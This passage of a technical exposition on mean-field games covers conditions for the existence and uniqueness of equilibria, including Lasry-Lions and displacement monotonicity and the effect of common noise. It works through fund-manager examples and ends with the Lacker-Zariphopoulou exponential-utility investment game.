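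The slope, cTθ/(1 + cT), also depends on the length of the game, T. For any θ, it is close to zero when T is small, because managers have little time to act on their expectations. M is then a contraction, which brings any two guesses closer together, so applying it repeatedly to any guess leads to the only fixed point. *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2014) uses a contraction argument to prove existence over short horizons in a much wider class of games, and notes that an equilibrium may not exist over long horizons.

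An equilibrium may not exist when managers are compared with the average throughout the period. Suppose the euro game has a running cost ½(X − θm(t))², with θ = 2, instead of its final cost. In equilibrium, the average of the managers' best responses satisfies m″ = −m, which gives m(t) = m₀ cos(T − t)/cos T. With m₀ = 10, the final average is 18.5 if the game lasts one unit of time and 141 if it lasts 1.5. There is no equilibrium at T = π/2, about 1.57, where cos T = 0.

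Now let a general coupling function F(m) replace θm as the target. The manager's control problem doesn't change, since the target is still a fixed number in step 2, so

M(m) = (m₀ + cT F(m))/(1 + cT).

There is exactly one equilibrium if the slope of F always stays below some number smaller than 1 + 1/(cT). This bound approaches 1 as the horizon grows. For the quadratic game, the uniqueness condition of Hua and Luo is that the slope of F never exceeds 1. This is stricter than necessary for any one horizon, but works for all of them, and also when the agents face common noise. (General theorems on existence and uniqueness follow in the next section.)

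### A game with three equilibria

A curved F can produce several separate equilibria. Let F(m) = 4 tanh(m). The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero, so managers exaggerate small movements of the crowd but never aim for more than 4 million euros either way. If the average position is 0.1, they want about 0.4. Suppose that the average starts at m₀ = 0 and cT = 1. Then

M(m) = 2 tanh(m),

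which meets the diagonal at 0 and at about ±1.915.

If all managers expect an average of zero, their target is zero, and the average stays there. If they all expect 1.915, their target is 3.83, and going halfway to it takes the average to 1.915. Expecting −1.915 works the same way, with borrowed euros. The funds and the market are the same in all three equilibria, and only the managers' expectations of each other differ.

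The slope of M is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at the outer equilibria. Applying M repeatedly therefore moves a nonzero guess near zero further from zero, and moves a guess near an outer equilibrium closer to it. Starting from 0.1, the successive guesses are 0.20, 0.39, 0.75, 1.27, 1.71 and 1.87, and they converge to 1.915.

Several equilibria exist only if the managers have enough time and their starting average, m₀, is close enough to zero. The slope of M at zero is 4cT/(1 + cT), which exceeds 1 only if cT is greater than 1/3. Otherwise, zero is the only equilibrium when m₀ = 0. With cT = 1, there are three equilibria if m₀ is within about 1.07 of zero. If m₀ = 0.5, they are about 2.20, −0.26 and −1.59.

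When there are several equilibria, the definition doesn't determine which one will occur. One answer is to pick the equilibrium with the lowest cost. When c = T = 1, this is the equilibrium at zero. Each manager's expected cost is 3.67 higher at the outer equilibria, because managers there trade towards a target that they reach only halfway.

*Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (Cecchin and Dianetti, 2026) studies the N-player version of a class of games that includes this one. The mean-field game has three equilibria, but for large enough N the finite game has exactly one open-loop Nash equilibrium. As N grows, the average position in the finite game approaches either the path to 1.915 or the path to −1.915, each with probability ½, and never the path that stays at zero.

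Their proof relies on an auxiliary function. For the euro game with c = T = 1 and m₀ = 0, it is

Φ(m) = m² − 4 log cosh(m).

The derivative of Φ, 2m − 4 tanh(m), is zero exactly when M(m) = m, so Φ is flat at all three equilibria. Φ has its lowest value, −1.31, at ±1.915, and a local peak at zero. Cecchin and Dianetti show that the average position in large finite games approaches only the minima. These outer equilibria can minimise Φ and still be worse for every manager than the equilibrium at zero, because Φ is not any manager's cost. If the starting average is 0.5, the corresponding function has a single lowest point, at 2.20, and large populations approach only that equilibrium.

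A finite population leaves zero because the funds' own noise doesn't cancel completely. Averaged over N funds, it acts like a common noise of size s/√N and pushes the average slightly to one side. Managers see this and expect the crowd to continue in that direction, and their trading fulfils the expectation. By symmetry, both directions are equally likely.

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom found the same split in a related game. The managers' target in their game is 1 when the average is above a certain level, −1 when it is far enough below zero, and varies linearly in between. The game also has exactly three equilibria. Large finite populations again approach the outer two with probability ½ each, while the middle one has the lowest cost.

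Selecting an equilibrium by cost is also questionable, because the choice can depend on a payment that affects nobody's behaviour. Suppose a regulator paid every manager in the euro game a bonus of 2m², where m is the final average. No manager can influence m, so no best response would change, and the three equilibria would stay the same. But the outer two, where the bonus is 7.33, would now have the lowest cost, so a rule that selects by cost would select a different equilibrium.

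Adding a common noise term ε dB to every fund's position leaves the game with exactly one equilibrium, however small ε > 0 is. The average can no longer follow any of the three fixed paths, because shocks keep moving it. The equilibrium is instead a rule that gives the average trading rate for every time and every current average. In the game of Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, this rule comes from a version of Burgers' equation, a standard model of fluid flow. The common noise acts as viscosity, which smooths the flow and leaves only one solution.

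As ε shrinks, the rule becomes steeper around zero. In the limit it jumps there, so an average slightly above zero drifts up and one slightly below drifts down. The single equilibrium approaches the same equal split between the outer paths that large finite populations produce. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom treat this split as an equilibrium of the limiting game. Its average is random even though that game has no common noise, and the consistency condition holds separately for each of the two outcomes.

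## Conditions for existence and uniqueness

In the euro game, a formula for M shows how many equilibria there are. Most mean-field games have no such formula, and the guess is a path of population distributions instead of a number. General theorems use the shape of the costs instead. Some prove that an equilibrium exists, some prove that there is at most one, and the strongest prove both.

### Existence without uniqueness

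A continuous function that maps a closed, bounded interval into itself has a fixed point. When the managers' target is 4 tanh(m), the function M(m) = 2 tanh(m) lies between −2 and 2, so an equilibrium exists. There are three equilibria, but this argument proves only that there is at least one. When the target is 2m, M(m) = m + 5 maps no bounded interval into itself, and there is no equilibrium.

Schauder's fixed-point theorem extends the argument from guesses that are numbers to guesses that are paths. It requires a continuous best-response map that sends a closed convex set of guesses into itself. The resulting population paths must also form a compact family, meaning that every sequence of them has a convergent subsequence. Unlike bounded sets of numbers, bounded sets of paths often lack this property.

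Carmona and Delarue (2012), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games*, applied Schauder's theorem to games with a constant volatility, a drift that is linear in the agent's state and control, and convex costs. They describe the best response by the stochastic maximum principle instead of the HJB equation. In the euro game, let Y(t) be the extra cost that the manager expects from holding one more euro at time t. The manager trades at the rate −Y, and the two processes satisfy

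dX = −Y dt + s dW, with X(0) given,

dY = Z dW, with Y(T) = c(X(T) − θm).

The second line is a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE), an equation for a random process whose final value is given and whose earlier values must be found. Z, also unknown, measures how strongly Y reacts to shocks. Y has no drift because a manager who expected the marginal cost to rise would do better by trading more now and less later.

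Carmona and Delarue first prove existence for games in which the marginal cost of the state is bounded. Y and the trading speed then have bounds that don't depend on the guess. This bounds the fourth moment of the state, so the best-response map sends the set of guesses that satisfy this bound into itself. Every resulting path is a Brownian motion plus a drift of bounded speed, which gives compactness. The map is continuous because, if two guesses are close, the best response to one is nearly optimal against the other, and strict convexity then forces the two controls to be close. Schauder's theorem then gives an equilibrium. For unbounded marginal costs, they solve a sequence of games with bounded ones and pass to the limit.

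This last step needs a condition that keeps the average from running away along the sequence:

x · ∂ₓg(0, δₓ) ≥ −C(1 + |x|).

Here g(x, m) is the final cost of an agent at x facing the population m, and δₓ is a population concentrated at the point x. The condition limits how strongly a distant crowd can attract an agent at zero. The target 4 tanh(m) meets it, because no manager aims for more than 4 million euros. The target θm violates it for every θ > 0, since the attraction grows in proportion to the distance. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the game with θ = 0.5, even though that game has an equilibrium. Methods designed for quadratic costs give existence for all θ up to 1. Carmona and Delarue point out this gap and regard it as a consequence of treating general systems in a single framework.

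The existence theorem in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems* doesn't require costs to be convex in the state, and it allows the control to affect the volatility. An agent may then have several best responses. For example, ending at −1 or at 1 may be equally good for a fund at zero. Picking one response for each guess could make M jump across the diagonal without meeting it. The proof avoids this by using relaxed controls, under which an agent chooses a probability distribution over controls at each moment. Any mixture of two best responses is then also a best response, so the set of best responses is convex. Kakutani's theorem, which extends fixed-point arguments to maps whose values are convex sets, gives an equilibrium in relaxed controls.

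A further convexity condition lets us replace an equilibrium in which agents randomize their actions with an ordinary one. Each agent can then follow a non-random rule that depends only on the time and its current state, does at least as well, and leaves the population's distribution unchanged at all times. The distribution that agents assumed when choosing their actions is therefore still the one they produce. Like most existence proofs of this type, the argument gives no method for computing the equilibrium.

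Common noise destroys the compactness on which these proofs rely, because the guess is then a rule that covers every path of B. For example, if the game is divided into infinitely many periods, each shorter than the last, rule number n can set the average to 1 if B rises in period n and to −1 if it falls. All these rules are bounded, but any two of them disagree with probability ½, so no subsequence converges. Ahuja (2014) explains in *Wellposedness of Mean Field Games with Common Noise* that Schauder's theorem doesn't carry over because of this loss of compactness. René Carmona, François Delarue and Daniel Lacker got around the problem by replacing the common noise with a discrete approximation and then applying a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps, as *A Control Theoretical Approach to Mean Field Games and Associated Master Equations* (2024) summarises. Refining the approximation leads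 to a weak equilibrium, in which the average may depend on randomness other than the common noise. The equal split between the two outer equilibria of the euro game is an example.

Existence can also be proved using order instead of compactness. When agents want to be near the average, a higher guess of the average leads to a higher actual average. By Tarski's theorem, an increasing map on a suitable bounded ordered set has a smallest and a largest fixed point. With the target 4 tanh(m), repeatedly replacing the guess with the resulting average lowers it from 2 to the largest equilibrium, 1.915, or raises it from −2 to the smallest, −1.915. The method also works with common noise, but Hua and Luo note that it doesn't establish uniqueness.

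### Short horizons and weak coupling

Over a short horizon, the map M from guess to result is a contraction, as in the euro game, so Banach's theorem gives exactly one fixed point. The theorem doesn't require compactness, so it also applies with common noise. If the coupling is weak, the horizon doesn't have to be short. For example, in the euro game with θ between −1 and 1, M is a contraction for every T.

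Ahuja extends the short-horizon result backward in time. In his model, agents choose the rate of change a of their state at a running cost of ½a², and they face common noise. A contraction argument gives a unique solution over a final stretch whose length depends only on how steeply the marginal final cost responds to the agent's state and the population. The marginal cost at the start of this stretch then serves as the final condition for the stretch before it. Repeating the step covers a long game, unless the marginal cost becomes steeper at each step, which shortens the stretches.

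The euro game shows how that can happen. If the average position at time t is x̄, the average marginal cost in equilibrium is

c(1 − θ) x̄ / (1 + c(T − t)(1 − θ)).

For c = 1 and θ = 2, the slope in x̄ is −1 at the end of the game, −2 half a unit of time earlier and −10 at 0.9 units before the end. If each stretch can cover half the inverse of the slope's size, the stretches last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and never add up to a full unit of time. This matches the earlier finding that no equilibrium exists for θ = 2 when the game lasts one unit. For θ ≤ 1, the slope becomes flatter further back, and the stretches need not shrink.

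Ahuja proves that exactly one equilibrium exists over any finite horizon if the costs satisfy a monotonicity condition weaker than the earlier one by Lasry and Lions. The proof constructs the equilibrium on short time intervals and shows that they stay long enough to cover the whole horizon.

### The Lasry-Lions condition

Let X and Y be random states with distributions m and m′. The final cost g satisfies the Lasry-Lions condition if, for all such pairs,

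E[ g(X, m) + g(Y, m′) − g(X, m′) − g(Y, m) ] ≥ 0.

The first two terms are the costs to two populations when each agent faces its own population. The last two are the costs when each agent faces the other population instead. The condition therefore requires the total cost in the first case to be at least as high as in the second. This is natural for drivers on a road or traders whose purchases raise the price, because an agent's cost rises when more agents make the same choice.

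Uniqueness follows in a few lines. Suppose that a game has two equilibria, one with the control a and the final population m, the other with a′ and m′. If best responses are unique, a costs strictly less than a′ against m, and a′ costs strictly less than a against m′. Add the two inequalities. The costs of control appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

E[ g(X, m) + g(Y, m′) ] < E[ g(Y, m) + g(X, m′) ],

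and this contradicts the condition. The argument assumes that the population doesn't influence how an agent's state moves or what its control costs.

Now take the cost g(x, m) = ½(x − θm̄)², where m̄ is the mean of m. All terms cancel except the products of states and averages, and the Lasry-Lions expression equals

−θ (m̄ − m̄′)².

The Lasry–Lions monotonicity integral is negative for every θ > 0 whenever the two populations being compared have different averages. A fund's cost here is half the squared distance between its holding and its target, which is θ times the population average. For instance, let θ = 0.5 and compare a population in which every fund holds 10 with one in which every fund holds 6. In their own populations, the funds have costs of 12.5 and 4.5, a total of 17. If they swap populations but keep their holdings, their costs are 24.5 and 0.5, a total of 25, so the integral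 is 17 − 25 = −8. Funds are on balance better off in their own population because the target moves with the population average, and this can produce multiple equilibria.

The Lasry-Lions condition fails even when the attraction is too weak to produce a second equilibrium. The game with θ = 0.5 has only one equilibrium, because agents follow the average only partly and the average is pulled back towards zero. This pull does not appear in the Lasry-Lions expression, because any part of the cost that depends only on an agent's own state cancels out.

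### Displacement monotonicity

The newer condition uses marginal costs, so the agent's own cost counts as well. A final cost g is displacement monotone if

E[ (∂ₓg(X, m) − ∂ₓg(Y, m′)) (X − Y) ] ≥ 0

for all random states X and Y with distributions m and m′, however X and Y depend on each other. Imagine that every agent moves from Y to X. On average, agents who moved up must then have a stronger reason to come back down than before, even though the crowd has moved too.

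For g(x, m) = ½(x − θm̄)², the marginal cost is x − θm̄, and the expression equals

E|X − Y|² − θ (m̄ − m̄′)².

The square of the average move is never larger than the average squared move, so for θ ≥ 0 the expression is at least (1 − θ) E|X − Y|². A negative θ only adds to the expression, so the condition holds for all θ up to 1. If all funds move from 6 to 10 and θ = 0.5, the expression is 16 − 8 = 8, because the target rises by only 2 while the funds rise by 4. With θ = 1.5 the target would rise by 6, and the funds would have an incentive to go further.

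Ahuja introduced displacement monotonicity under the name weak monotonicity, and used the squared distance from the average as an example that satisfies it but not the Lasry-Lions condition. He also showed that the Lasry-Lions condition implies displacement monotonicity when costs are convex in the agent's own state. The implication can fail without convexity. A cost h(x) that doesn't depend on the population makes the Lasry-Lions expression zero, so it always satisfies that condition, but it is displacement monotone only if h is convex.

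His uniqueness proof follows the difference between two equilibria. Let ΔX and ΔY be the differences between the two states and between the two marginal costs. Both equilibria face the same noise, so it cancels out of ΔX, which changes at the rate −ΔY. The agent starts from the same state in both, so

E[ ΔX(T) ΔY(T) ] = −E ∫ (ΔY)² dt.

The right-hand side is at most zero, and the left-hand side is at least zero because Y(T) is the marginal final cost and g is displacement monotone. Both sides are therefore zero, and the two controls agree. The argument changes little with common noise, because the condition applies separately to each path of B.

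The proof also works if the displacement expression can be negative, provided it is never below −K E|X − Y|² and KT < 1. Since ΔX starts at zero, E|ΔX(T)|² is at most T E ∫ (ΔY)² dt, so the equation above still implies that the controls agree. In the euro game K = c(θ − 1), so uniqueness holds for θ < 1 + 1/(cT), and the equilibrium disappears at θ = 1 + 1/(cT).

*Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls* (2026) gives a version for finitely many players that includes running costs:

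C_a − T C_g − ½T² C_x > 0.

C_a measures how convex the running cost is in the control, and C_g and C_x measure how far the final and running costs fall short of monotonicity. The earlier euro game with the running cost ½(X − 2m)² had no equilibrium at T ≈ 1.57. For that game, the formula guarantees uniqueness up to T = √2 ≈ 1.41, so it is slightly conservative. The next table shows the three conditions for the euro game with the final cost, using cT = 1 and a starting average of 10.

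| θ | Lasry-Lions | Displacement monotone | Horizon condition | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | holds | holds | holds | 1 |
| 0.5 | fails | holds | holds | 1 |
| 1.5 | fails | fails | holds | 1 |
| 2 | fails | fails | fails | none |
| 3 | fails | fails | fails | 1 |

*Hidden monotonicity and canonical transformations for mean field games and master equations* (2024) obtains such results by a change of variables from classical mechanics, which can reveal monotonicity that is not apparent in the original costs. In the euro game, the change adds ½k(T)X(T)² to the final cost and subtracts the same amount, spread over time, from the running cost. If k′ = −k², the trading cost becomes ½(a − kX)², which is still convex. Choosing k(T) = c(θ − 1) makes the new final cost displacement monotone. Each manager's total cost changes only by a constant, so the equilibria are the same. The method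 works if k stays finite back to time zero, which again means θ < 1 + 1/(cT).

Recent work has extended displacement monotonicity to games in which agents respond to each other's controls, such as trading with price impact. According to *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control* (2025), these games also have at most one equilibrium if the costs satisfy a displacement condition. *Numerical analysis of first-order mean field games under displacement monotonicity* (2026) applies the calculation with ΔX and ΔY in discrete time to compare approximate solutions of games without noise.

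Much of the other work concerns the master equation, which describes the best payoff as a function of time, the agent's state and the population's distribution. A sufficiently smooth solution implies that the equilibrium is unique and that the equilibria of large finite games converge to it. When several equilibria exist, the best payoff depends on which one occurs, and *Global Well-Posedness of Displacement Monotone Degenerate Mean Field Games Master Equations* (2023) notes that the classical theory of the equation then breaks down in finite time. The paper proves that smooth solutions exist for displacement monotone games even if agents have no individual noise. *Monotone solutions to mean field games master equation in the L2-monotone setting* (Meynard, 2025) defines solutions that needn't be differentiable in the population's distribution and proves that they are unique and stable. For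 games of controls, *Unconditional well-posedness of the master equation for monotone mean field games* (2026) and *The global well-posedness for master equations of mean field games of controls* (2026) solve the equation over any time horizon, under either the Lasry-Lions condition or a weakened displacement condition.

The last row of the table shows that an equilibrium can also be unique when agents follow the crowd very strongly. Mou and Zhang (2022), in *Mean Field Game Master Equations with Anti-monotonicity Conditions*, explain this by noting that a curve on a graph meets the diagonal once if it is decreasing, and also if its slope always exceeds 1 by some margin. Their anti-monotonicity condition reverses the usual inequalities and requires the reversed ones to hold strongly enough. It typically applies to final costs that are concave in the agent's own state, so that agents prefer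 extreme positions. The euro game with θ = 3 only resembles such a game. It has a unique equilibrium at cT = 1 but none at cT = 0.5, whereas Mou and Zhang's result holds for every horizon.

### Uniqueness through common noise

Common noise can make an equilibrium unique without any limit on how strongly agents follow the crowd. A simple equation shows how. Starting from x = 0, x′ = 2 sign(x)√|x| has infinitely many solutions, because x can stay at zero for any length of time and then leave along a parabola, upward or downward. With a little added noise, x can't stay at zero, and the equation has only one solution.

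Rinel Foguen Tchuendom applied this idea to games with linear dynamics and costs that are quadratic in the agent's own state and control. The population average may enter through any functions that are bounded and Lipschitz (limited in slope). Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom recount that, with any positive amount of common noise, every game in this class has exactly one equilibrium. The class includes the euro game with the target 4 tanh(m).

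The proof relies on the quadratic structure. Given the path of B, the distribution of the agents around their average doesn't depend on the common noise, so the average is the only unknown. Common noise moves the average up and down, which keeps it from staying at the point where the equilibria separate. In a general game, the spread and shape of the distribution matter too, and a single Brownian motion doesn't move them in every direction. Delarue extended the result to a larger class of games, but needed a common noise with infinitely many components.

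Boundedness matters as well. If the target is 2m and cT = 1, common noise doesn't create an equilibrium. Everything in the game is linear, so taking expected values over B gives the old equation, m = m + 5, which has no solution.

In the game of Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, the slope of the rule that describes this unique equilibrium is at most a constant divided by ε², where ε is the volatility of the common noise. As ε goes to zero, the equal split between the outer paths occurs only if the average starts at exactly zero. From any other starting point in the range with three equilibria, only one equilibrium remains, and its average keeps its initial sign.

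*Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games* (2021) uses the same effect to search for equilibria, treating common noise as a way to explore the possible averages.

### Why investment games fall outside most theorems

In the investment games, a manager's holding multiplies the noise, whereas Carmona and Delarue assume a constant volatility and Ahuja's agents control only their drift. Foguen Tchuendom's theorem also requires a common noise B that moves the average regardless of what the agents do, but managers who hold no risky assets are not exposed to B.

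The theorem in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems* allows a controlled volatility, but not common noise. It also requires a cost that restrains the control. If volatility is proportional to the control, the running cost must grow faster than the square of the control. The investment games have no running cost for large holdings and no upper limit on them, so only the risk to final wealth discourages managers from taking enormous positions.

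Exponential utility violates an assumption of the general theorems, which is that payoffs grow no faster than some power of the state, often the square. With δ = 1 and money in millions of dollars, a manager's disutility is exp(−(X − θX̄)), so each $10 million fall in the score X − θX̄ multiplies it by about 22,000.

Both monotonicity conditions fail too. If every manager becomes richer by the same amount, the Lasry-Lions expression is negative for any θ > 0. For displacement monotonicity, suppose that θ = 0.5 and that half of the managers have wealth 1 and half have 11. If the poor managers move to 2 and the rich ones to 19, the average rises from 6 to 10.5. The benchmark θX̄ then rises by 2.25, so the poor managers' score falls from −2 to −3.25 and their marginal utility becomes about 3.5 times as large. The rich managers' marginal utility stays close to zero, so the displacement expression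 is about −9.2. Similar examples exist for every positive θ.

The payoff causes more trouble here than the noise does. For two equilibria of an investment game, the noise doesn't cancel out of ΔX, because the holdings differ. But at an optimal holding, a slightly larger position brings no gain, and this makes all the extra terms add up to zero. What remains is

E[ ΔX(T) ΔY(T) ] = 0.

If the final cost is ½(X − θX̄)² with θ < 1, with or without a reward proportional to wealth, the left-hand side is at least (1 − θ) E|ΔX(T)|², so the two final wealths must be equal. Quadratic criteria can therefore still lead to uniqueness when the control multiplies the noise, but exponential utility gives no such lower bound.

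Campi and colleagues prove general results for games in which agents control the volatilities from their own noise and from the common noise separately, whereas a manager with a single risky asset has only π. Each agent chooses a final state instead of a path of controls, and solving a BSDE then gives the controls that lead to it from the given starting point. When there is no running cost and the dynamics are linear, they prove that the equations for the equilibrium have exactly one solution. They also apply the method to investors with a quadratic relative-performance criterion.

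Souganidis and Zariphopoulou (2024), in *Mean field games with unbounded controlled common noise in portfolio management*, list extending the master equation to unbounded controls of the noise among the field's main open problems. Their model lacks Lipschitz payoffs, a compact set of controls and monotonicity in the population's distribution, but they solve it by finding explicit formulas. Lacker and Zariphopoulou also found their constant equilibria for exponential and power utility by guessing a form and checking it, so their uniqueness result covers only equilibria of that form.

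## Exponential utility and the arithmetic average

The general theorems don't cover the investment games, but one of them is simple enough to solve by hand. In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, Lacker and Zariphopoulou study managers with exponential utility whose score is X − θX̄, where X is the manager's own final wealth and X̄ is the arithmetic average of final wealth across managers. The managers may differ in starting wealth ξ, risk tolerance δ, competition weight θ, and the growth rate μ and volatilities σ and ν of their assets. Following the definition of equilibrium, we guess the average, find one manager's best response to it, and require that response to reproduce the average.

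### The average fund when holdings are constant

Because the guess must cover every path of B, Lacker and Zariphopoulou guess a strategy for the other managers and calculate the average from it. The strategy α gives each type a holding that never changes, so a manager who follows it has wealth

X(t) = ξ + α (μt + νW(t) + σB(t)).

Averaging over types and own noise, with the path of B fixed, leaves

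X̄(t) = E[ξ] + E[μα] t + E[σα] B(t).

E[μα], the population average of growth rate times holding, is the average fund's expected profit per year. E[σα] is the average fund's exposure to the common noise, the amount it gains when B rises by 1. Suppose half the managers hold $1 million of the base-case asset, with μ = 0.08 and σ = 0.2, and the other half hold $3 million of a less volatile asset, with μ = 0.04 and σ = 0.1. The average fund's expected profit is then $100,000 a year, and the fund gains a further $250,000 if B rises by 1.

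The average fund has drift D = E[μα] and exposure C = E[σα] to B. A manager needs only D, C and the average starting wealth to know what the average fund will be worth on every path of B, however much the managers differ.

### One manager's best response

Now take one manager, whose type is known. A general payoff would require an HJB equation in time, the manager's wealth and the average. Exponential utility depends on the last two only through the score, so Z = X − θX̄ can serve as the only state. Subtracting θ times the change in the average from the change in the manager's wealth gives

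dZ = (μπ − θD) dt + νπ dW + (σπ − θC) dB, with Z(0) = ξ − θE[ξ].

This is the Merton problem with two changes. The score loses θD per year, and the common noise affects it only through the gap between the manager's exposure, σπ, and θ times the average fund's exposure. The HJB equation for the best expected utility v(t, z) is

vₜ + max over π of { (μπ − θD) v_z + ½ [ν²π² + (σπ − θC)²] v_zz } = 0, with v(T, z) = −exp(−z/δ).

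The expression in braces is still quadratic in π. Setting its derivative to zero gives

π = ( −μ v_z/v_zz + θσC ) / (σ² + ν²).

As in the Merton problem, try a solution that keeps the shape of the utility function, v(t, z) = −f(t) exp(−z/δ). Then −v_z/v_zz = δ, and the best response is

π = δμ/(σ² + ν²) + θσE[σα]/(σ² + ν²).

Substituting it back cancels the exponentials and leaves f′ = ρf with f(T) = 1, where

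ρ = (μ + θσC/δ)² / (2(σ² + ν²)) − θD/δ − ½ (θC/δ)².

So f(t) = exp(−ρ(T − t)). Since f is positive, v is concave in z, and the holding is optimal by the verification theorem.

The best response does not depend on t or z. So when competitors never change their holdings, the manager does best by choosing a holding at time zero and keeping it, even though the manager is allowed to trade on any information about past prices. The only limit on the holding is that its expected square, integrated over the whole period, must be finite.

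### The second term is a hedge

The first term of the best response is the Merton portfolio. The second can be explained by treating θX̄(T) as a debt that the manager must pay at the end, and whose size depends on the market. The manager can't cancel this debt but can hold assets that gain value when it grows. Lacker and Zariphopoulou interpret the finite game this way, with the manager as someone who has sold a promise to pay an uncertain amount.

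Suppose for a moment that the manager cares only about keeping the score steady. The variance of the score grows at the rate

ν²π² + (σπ − θC)²,

which is smallest at π = θσC/(σ² + ν²). This is exactly the second term. The best response is therefore the sum of the portfolio that the manager would choose with nobody to beat and the holding that best offsets the movements of the benchmark.

In the base case, let θ = 0.5 and suppose that every other manager holds $1 million. The average fund's exposure to B is then 0.2, so the benchmark rises by $100,000 when B rises by 1. An extra $0.5 million of the manager's own asset would offset this rise completely, but it would also add that asset's own noise. The variance rate is 0.01 with no hedge, 0.005 with a hedge of $0.25 million, and 0.01 again with a hedge of $0.5 million. The manager therefore chooses a hedge of $0.25 million and holds $1.25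 million in all.

The hedge is smaller when the asset's own noise accounts for more of its variance, and it vanishes if the asset doesn't respond to the common noise. A manager who specialises in such an asset is still worse off when the market raises the benchmark, but cannot hedge against this.

A manager's own risk tolerance does not affect this extra holding. In the example, a very cautious manager with δ = 0.1 would hold 0.1 without competition and holds 0.35 in the game, while a bold one with δ = 10 goes from 10 to 10.25. The comparison therefore changes the portfolios of the most cautious managers by the largest proportion. They buy more shares because this reduces the uncertainty from the benchmark, which they dislike as much as any other uncertainty.

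*Mean Field Exponential Utility Game* (Fu, Su and Zhou, 2020) separates the two motives by giving each manager two stocks, one driven only by the manager's own noise and the other only by common noise. When growth rates don't depend on the noise, the holding of the first stock is of Merton type, and competitors' strategies affect only the holding of the second. Splitting the base-case asset in this way gives two stocks that each grow at 4 per cent with a volatility of 0.2. A manager who doesn't compete holds $1 million of each. If the others do this and the manager has θ = 0.5, the best response is still $1 million of the first stock but $1.5 million of the second. The hedge reaches its full size of $0.5 million because the manager can now buy it without taking on more own noise.

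### Why the average's growth doesn't matter

The drift D appears in the HJB equation only in the term −θD v_z, which doesn't contain π, so it doesn't affect the best response. Over the whole period, it subtracts a known amount, θDT, from the final score. Under exponential utility, a manager who is poorer by a known amount keeps the same dollar bets. For the same reason, starting wealth, average starting wealth and the length of the game don't affect the holding.

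If the others' assets grew at 30 per cent a year instead of 8, with the same volatilities and holdings, the average fund would earn $220,000 more per year, and a manager with θ = 0.5 would lose $110,000 of score. The best response would still be 1.25. A manager with exponential utility who is sure to fall behind has no reason to take more risk to catch up.

The others' growth rates matter indirectly, though, because they influence what the others hold. Managers with better assets buy more of them, which raises the average fund's exposure C and therefore the hedge.

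### The consistency condition

In equilibrium, the strategy α that everyone expected must be the best response of every type. This looks like a condition on a whole function of the type, but the best response depends on the others only through the number C. Multiply the best response by σ and average over the population:

E[σπ] = φ + ψ E[σπ],

where

φ = E[δμσ/(σ² + ν²)] and ψ = E[θσ²/(σ² + ν²)].

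The first constant, φ, is the exposure that the average fund would have if everyone held the Merton portfolio. The second, ψ, is the average of each agent's competition weight times the share of the asset's variance that comes from common noise. If everyone expects the average fund's exposure to be higher by 1, their best responses raise it by ψ. The graph of actual against expected exposure is therefore a straight line with slope ψ, as in the euro game with a linear target, and it meets the diagonal at φ/(1 − ψ).

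The theorem assumes that every agent has δ > 0, θ between 0 and 1, μ > 0, nonnegative volatilities that are not both zero, and finite φ and ψ. It has two cases:

- If ψ < 1, the game has exactly one constant equilibrium, π = δμ/(σ² + ν²) + θσ/(σ² + ν²) · φ/(1 − ψ).
- If ψ = 1, it has no constant equilibrium.

No other case can arise, because neither θ nor the share σ²/(σ² + ν²) is ever above 1. (The game with n managers has a constant equilibrium of similar form, which approaches this one as n grows.)

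In the base case with θ = 0.5, φ is 0.2 and ψ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average fund's exposure is 0.2/0.75 = 0.267 and the hedge is 0.333, so every manager holds 1.333, compared with the Merton holding of 1. Repeated guesses about what others hold converge quickly to 1.333. If managers expect the others to hold 1, they hold 1.25. If they expect 1.25, they hold 1.3125, and the next round gives 1.328.

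A manager who stayed at 1 while the others held 1.333 would be worse off. Leaving starting wealth aside, the manager's score after a year would have an expected value of 0.0267 and a variance of 0.0444, which the manager would value the same as receiving $4,444 for certain. Holding 1.333 would double both the expected value and the variance, and the manager would value that the same as a certain $8,889.

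When all managers are of the same type, the formula simplifies to

π = δμ / ((1 − θ)σ² + ν²).

This is the Merton portfolio with the common part of the variance reduced by the fraction θ. The same market shock hits the manager's fund and the benchmark, so only a fraction 1 − θ of it affects the manager's score. The fund's own noise counts in full because no other fund shares it.

Mixed populations work the same way. Suppose everyone has δ = 1 and θ = 0.5, but only half of the managers trade the base-case asset. The other half trade assets with the same growth rate and total variance, but all of that variance comes from each asset's own noise. Then φ and ψ fall by half, to 0.1 and 0.125. Managers in the first group each hold 1.143 instead of 1.333, because the average fund now moves less with the market. Those in the second group each hold 1, their Merton portfolio, because their assets cannot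 hedge the average fund's moves.

More generally, a manager who cares about the average buys more when the others are more tolerant of risk, are more competitive, or have assets with higher μ/σ. But it makes no difference whether the competitive managers are also the risk-tolerant ones, because δ enters only φ and θ enters only ψ.

### What the equilibrium is worth to a manager

The function f gives the value of the game as well as the holding. At time zero, the manager's prospects are worth the same as a certain score of ξ − θE[ξ] + δρT. Multiplying out ρ gives

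δρ = δμ²/(2(σ² + ν²)) − θD + θμσC/(σ² + ν²) − θ²ν²C²/(2δ(σ² + ν²)).

The first term is the value of the Merton portfolio per year. The second is the loss from the average fund's expected growth, the third is the expected profit on the hedge, and the last is the charge for the part of the benchmark's risk that the hedge can't remove. In the base-case equilibrium, they come to $40,000, −$53,333, $26,667 and −$4,444, for the total of $8,889 found above. The average fund's expected growth therefore affects how well off the manager is, even though it doesn't affect the holding.

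The calculation also works from any later moment. If a manager has wealth x at time t and the average is x̄, the best expected utility still within reach is

−exp( −(x − θx̄)/δ − ρ(T − t) ).

This is essentially an explicit solution of the master equation, and such solutions are rare. The best payoff normally depends on the population's whole distribution, but here it depends on that distribution only through its mean. Lacker and Zariphopoulou treat this point informally because the master equation had no settled definition for populations with different types of agents.

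### One stock for everyone

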